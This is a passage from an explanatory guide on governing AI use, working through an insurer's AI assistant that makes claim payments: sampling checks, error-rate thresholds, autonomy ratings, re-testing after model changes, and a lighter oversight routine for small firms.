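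After launch, adjusters check 200 random payments a month, and three or more errors trigger an alarm. With an error rate of 0.3 percent, false alarms should be rare, occurring in about 2 percent of months. If the rate rose to 2 percent, each monthly check would have about a three in four chance of catching it.

Permission to make payments raises the rating from low to medium, even though the model is the same. The assistant's autonomy rises from 1 to 4 on Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale because nobody reviews routine payments before they go out. A new model version in September would prompt a review of the rating but might not raise it. If the new version fails the test on stored claims and the supplier retires the old one before anyone fixes the problem, adjusters go back to handling the payments.

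Raising the limit to $5,000 would require another record. If the average payment rose to $2,500, the insurer would break even at an error rate of only 0.3 percent, so the May test would no longer be sufficient. Supporting a maximum error rate of 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 approvals with no errors.

### What a small organization can leave out

A ten-person firm doesn't need its own capability thresholds, doubling-time estimates or review committee. Even for large banks, the Federal Reserve guidance describes a lighter routine for unimportant models, in which the bank lists them, monitors their performance and watches for conditions that would make them important. A small firm can treat most of its AI uses this way.

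It should still keep a one-page inventory and 20 or 30 test tasks to run when a model changes, and hold a review every six months. It also needs someone who can switch each system off, and a deputy to cover holidays. It can skip measuring rare errors if it never lets AI act alone where one error would be serious.

Thirty tests without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 10 percent. That may be acceptable for letters that someone reads before sending them, but not for automatic payments. A small insurer with 50 claims a month would need more than a year to complete the 775-claim test, whereas a person could approve each month's claims in about eight hours.
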